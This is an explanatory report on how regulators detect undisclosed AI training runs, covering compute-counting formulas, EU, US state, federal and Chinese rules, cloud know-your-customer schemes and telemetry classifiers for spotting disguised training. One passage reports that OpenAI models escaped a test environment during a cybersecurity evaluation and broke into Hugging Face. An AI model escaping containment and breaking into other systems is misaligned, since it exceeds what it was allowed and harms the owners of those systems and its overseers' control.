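# How regulators detect undisclosed AI training runs and unregistered developers

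## What developers must declare and how declarations fail

Several governments require companies that train large artificial intelligence (AI) models to report them to a public authority, and all of these systems rely on the developer to come forward. In the European Union, a developer must send a notice when a model passes a certain size. New York will soon require developers to disclose their name and ownership before they start work on a large model. China requires a filing from companies that open a chatbot to the public.

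An *undeclared training run* is one that a developer was legally required to report but did not. An *unregistered developer* is a company that was required to register or file with an authority but did not. To find either, a regulator must look for evidence that the developer did not volunteer: customer records at companies that rent out computing power, electricity use at data centres, chip sales, job postings, satellite images, the behaviour of the models, and accounts from employees. What the regulator looks for depends on how the law measures a model, and nearly all of these laws measure it by the computation that went into it.

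### Counting training compute

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them. Chips process data, compare the model's output with a target and adjust the parameters to reduce the error, repeatedly for weeks or months. Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, its attempts at tasks are scored, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026), writing on behalf of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference and is separate from training.

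Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the speed of a chip or cluster. Lawmakers like to use training compute because a developer knows it before the model exists, outsiders can check it without seeing the model, and it tracks cost, which spares small firms. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives these reasons and describes two ways to calculate training compute.

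One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model processes the token. About four more happen when the training software uses the model's error to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

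The other starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's advertised speed that the run achieves. A cluster of 20,000 AI accelerators (chips built for AI), each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of an Nvidia H100, performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second at 40% utilisation. It passes 10^25 FLOP after about 14 days and 10^26 after about 145 days. A cluster a tenth of that size would need about 145 days to reach 10^25.

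Outsiders can rarely use the first formula, because developers keep parameter and token counts secret. The number of chips and the length of a training run are harder to hide, so most detection methods use the second formula. Its result also depends on utilisation and number format. If the true utilisation in the example were 30%, the cluster would need 19 days to reach 10^25; at 50% it would need fewer than 12. Erben and colleagues note that halving the number of bits per value typically doubles a chip's speed, so an investigator who counts the chips correctly but guesses the wrong format is off by a factor of two.

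The two formulas give different results even with full information. Across 23 pairs of estimates that the research group Epoch AI compiled, they differed by a factor of about 1.4, with wide variation between pairs. The hardware figure usually serves as an upper bound because it counts all the computation the chips did. The choice of formula can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. A model that comes to 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the parameter formula, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, could come to 1.1 × 10^25 by the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and take the geometric mean, which here is just under 10^25.

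A larger uncertainty is which compute to count. The EU's AI Act counts "cumulative" compute, and under Recital 111, one of the Act's explanatory passages, this includes activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. Erben and colleagues propose counting every operation that contributes directly to the deployed model's parameters and ignoring abandoned experiments. They would also exclude compute used to generate text with other models if the developer could reuse that text elsewhere, though they concede that Recital 111 counts synthetic data.

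Leaving out the compute used to generate training data can greatly understate a training run's total. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A developer who counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues count both. Reinforcement learning on language models also involves generating data and learning from it, though the ratio is far less lopsided, and it makes up a growing share of training compute. For R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, they estimate that everything after pretraining took about 20% of the compute.

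### Notice and documentation in the European Union

The AI Act comes closest to a duty to report a training run. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size. The Commission may also designate a model on other grounds, such as its parameter count, its data or its reach in the EU market, according to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

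The deadline for a notice depends heavily on how one reads the words about learning that a model *will* meet the condition. Developers plan spending of tens of millions of dollars on computing in advance, so they can foresee meeting it. Erben and colleagues infer that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main pretraining run begins, though they rely on limited public information about how companies plan. If the clock starts then, a notice could be due before the run begins. If it starts only when the model crosses the threshold, the developer with the 20,000-chip cluster could wait until about day 28 of the run to file.

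Article 53 covers general-purpose models of any size within the Act's scope. Providers must keep technical documentation, including the compute and time that training took, and hand it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They need not send it in unprompted. For a model below 10^25 FLOP, then, the record may exist and be perfectly accurate while no official knows there is anything to ask for. (The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and sent its first information requests that month.)

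### The American states

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with laws on the most advanced models: California, New York and Illinois. The laws differ on whether a developer must identify itself, although they are often grouped together as transparency laws.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework describing their safety practices; the law also protects employees who report violations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Any developer above the compute threshold, regardless of revenue, must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if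 danger is imminent, according to the committee's analysis of the bill.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* does not require developers to tell the state when a training run begins or ends. The public learns of a model when the developer deploys it. However, the law requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, so the office may learn of a model that the public has never seen. More requirements may follow. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

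New York's RAISE Act goes further and creates something like a register. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services that gives its identity, its contact details and, if it is privately held, its owners (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). It must also pay a share of the department's costs. The filing duty is unusual because it covers development and so applies before training begins. But the law takes effect only on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so in December 2026 nobody can yet be an unregistered developer in New York. The department also still has to write rules under the law.

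AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing, and up to $1 million for a first violation of other kinds and $3 million for later ones. A developer that stayed off the register for a full year would owe $365,000. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, ten hours on the 20,000-chip cluster costs more than that full-year penalty.

Illinois passed its AI Safety Measures Act in July 2026. In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese analysis of how the law treats unreleased models, Zhang Ying of the Internet Law Review points out that the act makes development itself a trigger for obligations and requires a yearly outside audit. But Zhang notes that its core disclosures are still due only when a developer deploys a new or substantially changed model. An auditor working inside the company is almost the only person in any of the three states whose job might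 uncover a run the developer had not mentioned.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States briefly required companies to report training runs under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Companies had to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of clusters that could reach 10^20 FLOP/s, equal to 100,000 of the chips in the example at full speed, had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A companion proposal would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

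Its replacement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House said six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A company that broke such a promise would be embarrassed and might face political trouble, but it would not be breaking a reporting law. "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress that would change that, none of which has become law. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would also require approval before release.

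China regulates public AI services rather than training runs. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies whose public services could shape opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. The measures set no compute threshold, and they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An unfiled chatbot is fairly easy to spot because its users can see it. A developer that keeps a large model inside its laboratory doesn't have to file under these measures, however much compute it used for training.

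### Training that breaks no rule

If the 20,000-chip cluster were in California, a training run on it would stay below every general compute threshold described here for the first two weeks. From then until about the 145th day, it would be above the EU's threshold but below California's, so a developer with no plans to offer the model in Europe could legally train for nearly five months without declaring anything. Even after the run passed California's threshold of 10^26 operations, the developer would not have to announce it. The legislators knew they were leaving gaps. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), they acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

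On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. The post drew wide attention because laboratories normally keep these figures secret. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and warned that a 10^26 threshold on its own would miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

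In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) writes that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and thought the news looked really bad for most of the proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed. "Most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to be above 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov, who is outside the company, guesses that matching one of them, Fable 5.0, would still take about 10^26 FLOP even with the newest training methods. If he is right, the work still needs something like 20,000 chips for five months, which would be hard to hide.

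The statement also bears on where the EU should set its threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise it to 10^26 because 10^25 caught too many older models for officials to examine. Their concern about workload was reasonable, but the recommendation looks worse in hindsight because, at the higher threshold, the presumption of systemic risk would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026.

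Some models are never released outside the company that develops them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model for internal use only. This led Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, to ask whether the AI Act applies to such a model.

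The case against rests on the Act's text, which places duties on a "provider" who puts a model on the EU market and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point from its definition of a general-purpose model. Zhang, in 虎嗅网, concludes from these provisions that the model in the Hugging Face affair probably fell outside the Act, though this is arguable. The law firm Weil similarly advises clients in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that purely internal use is generally out of scope, provided that the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights.

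Those conditions leave room to argue that the Act covers in-house models. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that the Commission's guidelines include some internal use among their examples of placing a model on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes four ways the Act's scope article could cover in-house models and tests them against the Act's exceptions. The exception for scientific research is the most complicated. Andrš concludes that companies cannot assume the models they keep in-house are out of scope.

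The exclusion depends largely on how the word "essential" is interpreted. A model that exists only as a laboratory experiment looks safely excluded. One that writes the code for a company's commercial products is a harder case, and a model that breaks into other people's servers has arguably affected somebody's rights. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, an official who discovers an unreported run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP cannot tell whether it is a violation without finding out what the company did with the model or meant to do with it.

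### Three ways a declaration fails

Where a duty to declare applies, a developer can breach it by understating compute, by leaving out a run, or by never making itself known. Erben and colleagues treat the last two as one problem, undeclared runs, but they leave a regulator in quite different positions, because a developer that leaves out a run has still made itself known.

When a developer understates its compute, the regulator at least has a declaration that names the model and gives a figure. It can then ask for the inputs to both formulas and check whether the results roughly agree. A tenfold gap needs explaining, but a gap of 1.4 times proves nothing because honest estimates can differ by that much. Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. However, such a model could also come from an efficient developer, and according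 to the McCandlish statement, Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Developers can also understate compute by mistake, since there is no standard method of counting and two careful engineers could disagree about synthetic data.

When a known developer leaves out a run, the regulator has no declared figure to test, but it knows whose clusters and cloud accounts to examine. It can compare how much those chips could have computed with the work the developer declared. In a year, the 20,000-chip cluster could produce about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for 25 runs at the EU threshold. Most of the gap between that capacity and the declared total will have an innocent explanation, because companies use the same chips for inference and for experiments they later abandon. The gap shows that a hidden run was possible, but proving that one took place requires distinguishing training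 from the chips' other work.

If a developer has never made itself known, the regulator doesn't know who it is and has to search among everyone who owns or rents enough chips. The size of that group depends heavily on the threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 145 days takes 20,000 chips of the kind in the example, and few organisations have that many. A run of 10^25 FLOP in the same time takes 2,000, which a company can rent without building anything or hiring a large staff. The first outsider to deal with such a developer will often be the firm that rents it the chips.

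## Compute providers checking and reporting their customers

A compute provider, a company that rents out computing power, knows who pays for its chips, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Banks must collect similar information through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and since 2023 researchers and lawmakers have tried, with only partial success, to extend these checks to cloud computing. The EU's AI Act and the laws in California and New York put their duties on developers, so these laws don't require a cloud company that notices a large undeclared training run to tell anyone.

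### From an order to a report

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out a detailed design of such a scheme for the US government. Suppose a start-up asks a cloud company for 2,000 H100 chips for 145 days, enough for a run of about 10^25 FLOP. The cloud company would first identify the start-up from its proof of incorporation, tax number, registered address and list of directors. It would then identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who substantially controls the start-up or owns at least 25% of it, and check all of this information against government registries. The start-up would also have to say in general terms what it wants the chips for, and give details of anyone it sublets them to.

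The provider can apply a size threshold without looking at the customer's data because it bills by the chip-hour. This order comes to about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. To convert chip-hours into operations, the provider also needs the utilisation, which it may have to guess. If it assumes that the chips run at full speed rather than at 40%, its count passes 10^25 operations on day 58 instead of day 145. That cautious assumption gives nearly three months' warning but also flags some customers who never reach the threshold. Egan and Heim want the checks finished before a customer reaches it, including a customer who starts small and keeps adding chips.

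Providers would keep records on every customer above the threshold but report only those that match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Such a customer might appear on a sanctions list, have strong links to a country of concern, be unable to explain its funding, or want far more compute than the leading models require. These profiles suit one of the scheme's main aims, stopping foreign militaries from renting chips they cannot buy. But an American start-up with well-known investors that trains a model just above a legal threshold without disclosing it would match none of them. To find it, an authority would need reports on all customers above the record-keeping threshold, or the right to search the providers' records.

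The authority could then compare those names with its list of declared developers. New York's register will help because privately held developers must name their owners, so an official could recognise a developer that rents chips through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. A customer missing from the list would be a lead but not proof of an undeclared training run, because it may be running a finished model for the public or its training may have stayed below the threshold.

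*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for providers. As record keepers, they would hold usage data that investigators could later use to trace a model to whoever paid for it. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and test what developers declare. For example, if a developer declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP but its cloud bills pointed to 3 × 10^25, the gap would be too large to explain by the choice of formula for estimating compute. The paper argues that providers can probably already measure how much compute a customer used and distinguish some kinds of workload, but cannot see what data went into a model without access to the customer's files. It also recommends recording and validating domestic customers, whom the American plans of the time left out.

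### The rule that the Commerce Department proposed

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have covered only foreign customers. Before opening an account, an American provider would have to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If any of them were not, the provider would have to collect names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses the customer logged in from, and verify the customer's identity through documents or other means. It would also need a plan to restrict or close the accounts of customers it could not identify, and would have to keep its records for two years after an account closed.

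A provider that knew of a deal with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks would also have to report it within 15 days. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by declining to ask. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of chip. The department left the definition of a large model to later rules, so the proposal contained no compute threshold.

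In one of the proposal's worked examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer partly with cloud credits. The company must report this if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train a large model. In another, a modest training job turns out partway through to be producing a more capable model than planned, and the duty to report begins at that point.

The reporting deadlines were loose for a large cluster. If training began on the day of the deal, the 20,000-chip cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP a day before the report was due. If the customer came through a foreign reseller, the American provider would have 30 days to report. The penalties were serious, though, with civil fines of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For the start-up's $14 million order, the maximum would be $28 million, far more than New York will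 charge a developer for going a year without registering.

The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, when the policy database AGORA archived its text. Commerce does not appear to have finalized it since, and members of Congress were drafting bills in 2026 to require the same identity checks. The training reports lost their legal basis when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. The identity checks are based on an older order, 13984, from the end of Trump's first term, so a future rule could require them without the training reports.

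### Bills and export licences in 2026

A bill drafted by Representative Josh Gottheimer in January 2026 would make American cloud companies verify the identity of all foreign customers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If a customer had ties to a "specified foreign entity", a category in tax law that includes companies controlled from China, the cloud company would have to pass the results to the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the regulations. The draft's title mentions training AI models, but its operative clauses depend on who the customer is and contain no compute threshold or duty to report a training run.

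By June it was less clear what the plan would require of providers. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) says the Cloud Security Act would *allow* providers to report suspected misuse. According to the release, current law generally bars them from giving customers' records to the government, so reporting a suspicion is legally risky. Yet in the same release the co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, said the bill would require companies to verify their users, and Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also says it would impose KYC rules. Whether the bill allows or requires action matters because a provider has little commercial reason to report a customer who pays on time. The bill does not appear to have moved beyond its introduction.

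Another bill has gone further. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls from the sale of chips to their use over the internet. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) noted that month that the bill still needed Senate approval and the president's signature. In mid-November, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) mentioned only the House vote.

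The administration then addressed many of the same issues by regulation. Commerce had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to import. Chip licences introduced the first customer checks. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January requires a buyer in China that receives certain chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

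A broader rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, took effect on 19 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in those places. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also covers chips already delivered if a data centre later changes what it uses them for. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

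"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits per value. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. The rule counts linked data centres together if they share workloads, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by spreading chips across buildings. This is a stricter trigger for customer checks than anything in the AI laws.

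The control has a different purpose, however, so a Californian or French company that rents the same 760 chips in Malaysia raises no question under it, regardless of what the company trains or whom it fails to notify. The data centre must find out who its customers are, but the rule is not designed to give an AI regulator a list of them.

### Owners, resellers and providers abroad

Customer checks work best when the provider and the developer are separate companies, but among frontier developers they often are not. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic have long rented from cloud companies that also invested in them. Heim and colleagues would count a company's internal computing arm as a provider, so a developer could not avoid the checks by calling its usage internal. But the company would then be reporting on itself, which is close to the self-declaration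 the checks are meant to verify.

Requiring a developer that owns its chips to report on itself would still help, because its data-centre staff would have to supply a second set of figures and more employees would have to go along with any false report. A false statement to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison. But outside evidence, such as electricity use, is more useful for checking these developers. They are few and conspicuous, so they are far more likely to leave out a run than to go unnoticed altogether. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are therefore mainly a way to find developers that rent chips.

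A developer can still be hard to identify if it rents computing power through a reseller, which buys it in bulk and sells it on. The original provider sees one large customer with an ordinary business and may know nothing about the companies buying from it. The 2024 proposal would have required American providers to make foreign resellers run their own identification programmes, submit those programmes to Commerce within ten days of a request, and drop any reseller that failed to fix known problems within 30 days. Providers would have had to police companies that bring them revenue, using information those companies supplied.

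The investigation of Singapore's Megaspeed shows how slow enforcement can be. According to ABC News, the company provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, and the authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's sites the following month. The criminal inquiry was still open in November 2026, whereas the start-up's run would have finished in less than five months.

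Shell companies cause a similar problem one step earlier, when the provider asks who owns the customer. A firm with five equal shareholders has no owner who reaches the 25% threshold, so the provider has to judge who exercises substantial control. Egan and Heim expected ownership details to be easy to obtain because customers already give them to their banks, and they thought a new federal ownership register would also help. That looks less certain now because the Treasury exempted American companies from the register in March 2025. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) also describes a November proposal to change how often banks must collect ownership details from business customers.

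Some regulators have less power than others over compute providers abroad. Most large cloud companies are American, as Egan and Heim note, so the US government can regulate them directly and can influence many foreign data centres through controls on the chips they need. The European Commission has no comparable power. The duties it enforces apply to models placed on the EU market, but the training records may be held by a provider that has never dealt with the AI Office. Heim and colleagues warn that without international agreement, developers may move to places with weaker oversight.

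### The comparison with bank reporting

Banks have far more experience checking and reporting their customers than cloud companies do, and their record is mixed. American banks send reports of suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, which received about 4.6 million of them in fiscal year 2023. It also received about 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions, which banks must file when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day.

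Banks rarely hear from law enforcement about the suspicious activity reports they file. In a 2018 study of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, the banks that kept track said a median of 4% of their reports had led to a follow-up inquiry. The share that proved useful may be higher, because banks have an interest in showing that the reports are wasteful and investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The share that led to a prosecution is presumably lower, since many inquiries don't result in one.

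Reports from a compute scheme should be easier to follow up than banks' reports of cash transactions because there would be far fewer of them. Many honest businesses handle $10,000 in cash, but few companies rent $14 million worth of chips for one project. Officials could follow up every report even if there were several hundred a year. But a bank can see the payments it is judging, while a cloud company usually has to rely on what the customer says the chips are doing.

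Banking history also suggests that a reporting law achieves little until regulators enforce it. Egan and Heim write that regulators left the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and most banks ignored them. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, both reporting and evasion rose sharply. Customers split their cash deposits to stay under the reporting threshold, a practice called structuring, which Congress eventually made a crime in itself.

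The equivalent in computing is to divide a project among accounts or providers so that no single order exceeds the threshold. Egan and Heim would require each provider to look for a single customer posing as several, and would have providers share information with one another. They also ask the government for guidance on antitrust law, since the companies sharing customer information would be competitors. An authority could add up the orders itself if providers reported them at, say, a tenth of the legal threshold, but it would then receive many more reports about customers who had done nothing wrong. Compute providers also lack an international system like the one for banks, in which 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information.

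### Privacy and cost

Cloud companies market their services as private, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to look at a customer's data. Customers with valuable models may leave a provider that inspects their work. Egan and Heim reply that the checks need only what the provider already has from taking the order: the customer's identity, the number and arrangement of the chips, and the hours billed. This answers the objection well for identity and quantity but less well for the customer's purpose, because the same information may not show whether the customer was training a model or running one. Egan and Heim concede that a stated purpose is hard to verify. The checks would also create files of owners' home addresses and identity numbers. The 2024 proposal addressed this privacy risk by requiring encryption or similar safeguards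 and by limiting which employees could see the records.

The objection that customer checks would cost too much is also based on the experience of banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. They expect a compute scheme to cost far less because it would cover only a small number of customers at a few large providers. When they wrote, a threshold at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would have covered only a handful of models. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, and an identity check is a trivial expense on a project of that size.

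That reply does not apply to the 2024 proposal, which had no size threshold for its identity checks. They would have covered every foreign customer of an American cloud company, even someone opening a free trial account to host a website. January's House draft is just as broad. A regulator interested only in large training runs could check only customers renting at least a few hundred chips.

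## Recognising a training run in cloud records

A customer that tells a cloud company it wants 2,000 chips to run a chatbot may train a new model on them instead. Identity checks would not reveal this, and cloud companies normally promise not to look at their customers' code or data. But the companies record how customers use the machines, mainly to bill accurately and find faulty equipment. These records can show how much training a customer could have done and, less reliably, whether it did any.

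### What the records contain

Heim and colleagues catalogued the records that compute providers keep, partly through interviews with six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024. The table lists the records most useful for finding training runs.

| Record | What it reveals | Who collects it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | All providers, for billing |
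| Network layout | Whether the chips could work together on one model | All providers, to set up the cluster |
| Traffic between machines | Whether they are working on the same job, and how the job divides the work | Many providers, to monitor the equipment |
| Traffic to and from the outside | Whether the chips are serving users or exchanging data with another cluster | Most providers, some of which charge for it |
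| Use of each chip's processors and memory | Whether the work is steady or rises and falls | Some providers |
| Power draw | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Many providers |

The billing records are the most dependable because a customer can hardly use 2,000 chips and be billed for 200, even if it gives a false name. The customer has more influence over the other records because they depend on how its software runs. Heim and colleagues expect most ways of distorting those records to waste computing power, which is expensive on a project that costs tens of millions of dollars.

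Some customers rent "bare metal", machines on which they control all the software. This makes it hard for the provider to collect figures on processor and memory use, though it still runs the network. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores ways to measure signs of activity in a harder case, where an inspector trusts neither the machine nor the chip. These measurements use the chip's timing and memory behaviour instead of the manufacturer's counters.

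### The most a customer could have trained

Suppose a customer's bill shows 800 H100 chips for 100 days. That is 1.92 million chip-hours, or about 6.9 × 10^9 chip-seconds. At the H100's peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, the chips could have performed at most 6.9 × 10^24 operations in total, so it seems no training run on this cluster could have reached the EU's threshold of 10^25.

However, that peak speed is for 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would raise the limit to 1.4 × 10^25, and the bill doesn't show which format the customer used. But Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models at only 20% to 60%. Even at 60% with 8-bit numbers, the customer would have reached only 8.3 × 10^24. The provider could be fairly confident from the bill and the chip's specifications alone that this customer had stayed below the threshold.

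Heim and colleagues call an estimate of this kind a theoretical compute budget. If the provider also logs how busy the chips were, it can replace the assumed utilisation with a measured one to get an empirical compute budget. The empirical budget is more precise, but it is still an upper limit on the compute used for training, because some operations may have gone to other work.

Billing records are better for ruling out a training run than for proving one, because a customer who spent more than the threshold may have spent it all on inference.

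The limit also applies only to the chips on the bill, but the EU counts cumulative compute. If the customer with 800 chips started from a model already trained elsewhere with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it could pass 10^25 FLOP in about a month and a half at 16 bits and 60% utilisation, and its cloud provider would see nothing unusual.

A European regulator may not be able to get the bill. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud company for the records and submit them as proof of compliance. This would help an honest developer whose declared figure looked too low, but a developer that had never declared itself would have no reason to ask for the records.

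### Telling training from other work

To find out what the chips were doing, a provider has to look at patterns of use, which is called workload classification. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle for weeks and share their results each time. They therefore tend to stay evenly busy and exchange large amounts of data with one another, but little with the internet. When chips are used for inference, their activity usually rises and falls with demand, and they send answers out to users.

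Scientific computing is harder to separate from training on these grounds, because a climate simulation can also keep a cluster evenly busy for weeks. Heim and colleagues point out that AI work commonly uses less precise numbers than scientific computing, which helps distinguish the two. Chips can count operations by number format, but providers don't usually collect these counts for individual customers, and would need to explain this in their terms of service if they began doing so.

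A single measurement is rarely enough to identify a training run. One candidate is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, measured it on an H100 for 286 configurations that did not involve training, nearly all of them inference. In 101 of these (35%), it fell within the range typical of training.

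Researchers combine many measurements in a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples. They run jobs of known types, record the measurements and cut the recordings into short windows. Each window becomes a list of features, such as the average power draw, how much it varies and how regularly it repeats. The classifier learns which combinations of features distinguish training from other jobs, and the researchers test it on recordings it did not learn from. They have to put all windows from one run in either the learning set or the test set, because otherwise the classifier could do well on the test by recognising runs it had already learned from.

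The Massachusetts Institute of Technology published one of the larger datasets, with records of more than 3,000 jobs. Classifiers trained on it identified AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that such results would carry over to commercial clouds. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, whereas customers' software and equipment vary much more. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

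### Testing a classifier on disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari wanted to know whether a classifier would still work if customers tried to fool it. They used nine measurements that Nvidia's standard monitoring software reports: how busy the processors and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. They sampled each once a second, which does not noticeably slow the chip. They note that an earlier method based on more detailed counters added at least 1,200% to a job's running time.

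The researchers collected data on nine Nvidia chip models from four generations, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. No machine had more than eight chips. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The training runs included language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs.

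The classifier calculates 166 features for each window and passes them to a random forest, which takes a vote among 400 decision trees. The version intended for real use first determines whether a job is machine learning and then whether it is training. The second step uses only changes in power and memory use over time, not their absolute levels, so a customer can't escape detection just by keeping those levels low.

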